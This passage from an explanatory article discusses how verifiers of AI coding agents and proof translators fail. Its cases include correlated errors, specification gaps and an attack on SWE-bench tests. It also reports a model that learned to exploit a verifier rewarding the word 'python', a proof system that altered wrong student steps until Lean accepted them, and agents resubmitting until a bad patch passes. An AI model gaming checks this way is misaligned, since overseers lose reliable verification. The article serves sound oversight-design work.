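The other 4 errors go undetected because at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Those two verdicts are as consistent with each other as correct verdicts would be, so we can't tell them apart from correct ones without an answer key, even if we collect more unlabelled pairs.

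After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the test revealed 30–78% of the errors that two models' answers shared, depending on the dataset. For probes of the models' internal values, it revealed 5–77%. Training on both claims in each pair had pushed the probes towards consistent answers. A verifier that never contradicts itself would pass this test however many errors it shared with the system it checks, so the test can prove that there is a problem but can't rule one out.

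The two claims must also contradict each other. "The patch fixes the crash" and "The patch doesn't fix the crash on Windows" can both be true. Two models that correctly accept both would appear to share an error.

### Checkers that apply fixed rules

Some checkers don't use a language model. A type checker rejects code that uses the wrong kind of data, such as a name where a number should be. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic.

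Type checkers and proof checkers can be *sound*, which means that they never accept anything that lacks the property they check. For that property, the probability t(x) that a sound checker misses an error is zero on every item. The joint failure rate, E[b(x)t(x)], is therefore also zero, whichever items the agent gets wrong, and this requires no assumption about independence. Even an agent that had studied the checker's source code couldn't get a violation past it, unless the checker had a bug.

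A fuzzer gives a weaker guarantee. If the program crashes, it has a fault, regardless of any model's output. But a program that passes may still crash on an input the fuzzer didn't try.

Ghanem argues that the weakness of such checkers is that they ignore anything outside their rules. The smallest-circle mistake in the missile-launch programs would get past a type checker and a fuzzer, because the faulty programs run normally and return a wrong answer. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested a program that checks 15 relationships between the figures in a company's accounts. The program never flagged a correct set of accounts, but even at its strictest setting it missed 47% of the planted errors, because those errors broke relationships it didn't check. A project still needs a reviewer for such errors, and a measurement of its R.

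Models now write many of these checkers. *Bounded Loops* (2026) warns that a model that misses a case when writing a program may miss the same case when writing the checker for it. The checker would then apply its rules perfectly, but the rules would have the same gap as the program, so the checker's author matters as much as the program's.

Hand-built checkers also have faults. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, found 28 defects in its own verifier. One check used a number that the candidate program reported about itself instead of recomputing it. Another defect, a timing error, became apparent only when three language models produced identical output that differed from the supposedly correct answer.

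Sion and April had a similar problem. Their software couldn't run some of the verifier's tests and recorded them as failures, which helped block correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. They discovered the defect when the coding agent rejected the complaints and explained what had gone wrong.

### Errors in the specification

A fixed checker compares a program with a written specification. Suppose a specification lets any logged-in user download any invoice, when users should see only their own. A program that follows it has a security hole, but a proof that the program meets the specification is still valid. Every checker that works from this specification will accept the program, so adding more of them won't catch the hole.

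The same problem arises when a model translates a theorem into the language of Lean, a widely used proof checker. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) at first counted a translation as successful if Lean accepted the file. All five files in the first run were empty, and Lean accepted them because they contained nothing to reject. After the researchers required some content, the system produced a file that defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "true". Each new rule stopped one kind of failure but let another through, and later files had a correct definition but no theorem, or only half of the theorem.

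Readers can easily misjudge what a proof checker has verified, as a recent mathematical result shows. In 2026 OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Lean's check establishes that the theorem is true, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two proofs and finds that they differ in places. For example, one estimate in the written proof needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker.

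Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. A mathematician can rely on Lean for whether the theorem holds, but has to check the proof of the paper's stronger estimate separately before using it.

In a much simpler example, they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The statement is true, but Lean's approval does not apply to the original proof.

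*LeanSide* (2026) measured how often a system that helps students with proofs misrepresents their steps when translating them into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often Lean couldn't process a step because of the student's mistake, so the system altered the step until Lean could. The translation was therefore more likely to be wrong when the student was wrong, which is again correlated failure, even though the proof checker worked correctly.

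Writing a specification twice can expose errors in it. *AuXSpec* (2026) states what a program should do in two different forms and tries to prove that they agree. These attempts exposed errors in 31 problems (1.0% of the total), and for 26 of those the researchers found an input on which the two forms disagreed. The method can't catch a misunderstanding that appears in both forms, so people also compared each form with the original description. Ghanem argues that people must make this comparison, because only those for whom a system exists can decide what it ought to do.

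### Repeated attempts against a verifier

Coding agents often revise and resubmit their work until a reviewer accepts it. This makes a low false-acceptance rate much less reassuring. If a reviewer accepts 1% of bad patches, and an agent submits 100 different bad patches, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that the reviewer's errors on the patches are independent. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, point out that the result depends heavily on this assumption:

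| Bad patches submitted | If the reviewer accepts all or none | If its errors are independent | If it never wrongly accepts more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 100% |

To keep the total risk below 1% in every case, the reviewer would have to accept at most one bad patch in 10,000. A project could also limit the number of attempts. An R estimated from the agent's first attempts doesn't account for repeated attempts, because the merged patch is whichever one the reviewer accepts, and that may be a later one.

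Gupta and Joshi describe an attack on the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. An attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. Training a model against a verifier gives the model a huge number of attempts. In one experiment they cite, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

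A sound checker's false-acceptance rate stays at zero however many attempts an agent makes, so the agent can safely keep submitting proof attempts to Lean. But if the specification has a gap, the agent may well find it if it searches long enough.

### Guarantees that hold whatever the system does

A reviewer's miss rate is an average over one agent's errors, so a new agent can change it completely. Wan and colleagues ask when a guarantee can hold however the AI system changes, even if a malicious one replaces it. They study AI systems that propose actions for a machine to carry out, where a verifier can block those actions.

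Their answer is for the verifier to work out the full set of safe actions first and let the system choose only from that set. For example, a delivery robot's verifier might estimate that the nearest pedestrian is at least eight metres away, and allow only speeds at which the robot can stop within that distance. The robot's planner can then propose any number of speeds without adding to the risk, because every permitted speed is safe if the estimate is right.

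The remaining risk is the chance that the estimate is wrong at some point during the run or that the engineers' original safety analysis fails. If each has a 0.1% chance of happening, the total risk is at most 0.2%, whatever the planner does. A bad planner makes the robot stop more often but doesn't make it more dangerous.

This guarantee holds only if every command passes through the verifier and the robot has a safe fallback, such as stopping. The verifier must also keep its rules just as strict even when the planner reports high confidence, since a malicious planner would always do so.

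A verifier is also limited by the information it receives. Suppose two situations look identical to the robot's sensors, but a certain speed is safe in one and dangerous in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly allowing that speed and the chance of wrongly blocking it must add up to at least 100%. A verifier that allows the speed only 1% of the time in the dangerous situation must therefore block it at least 99% of the time in the safe one.

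A software project can use the same approach when it can list the safe actions in advance. For instance, it can restrict which files a coding agent may change and enforce the restriction whatever model the agent runs on. But nobody can list all the patches that would correctly fix a bug, so the project still needs a reviewer to judge the agent's patches.
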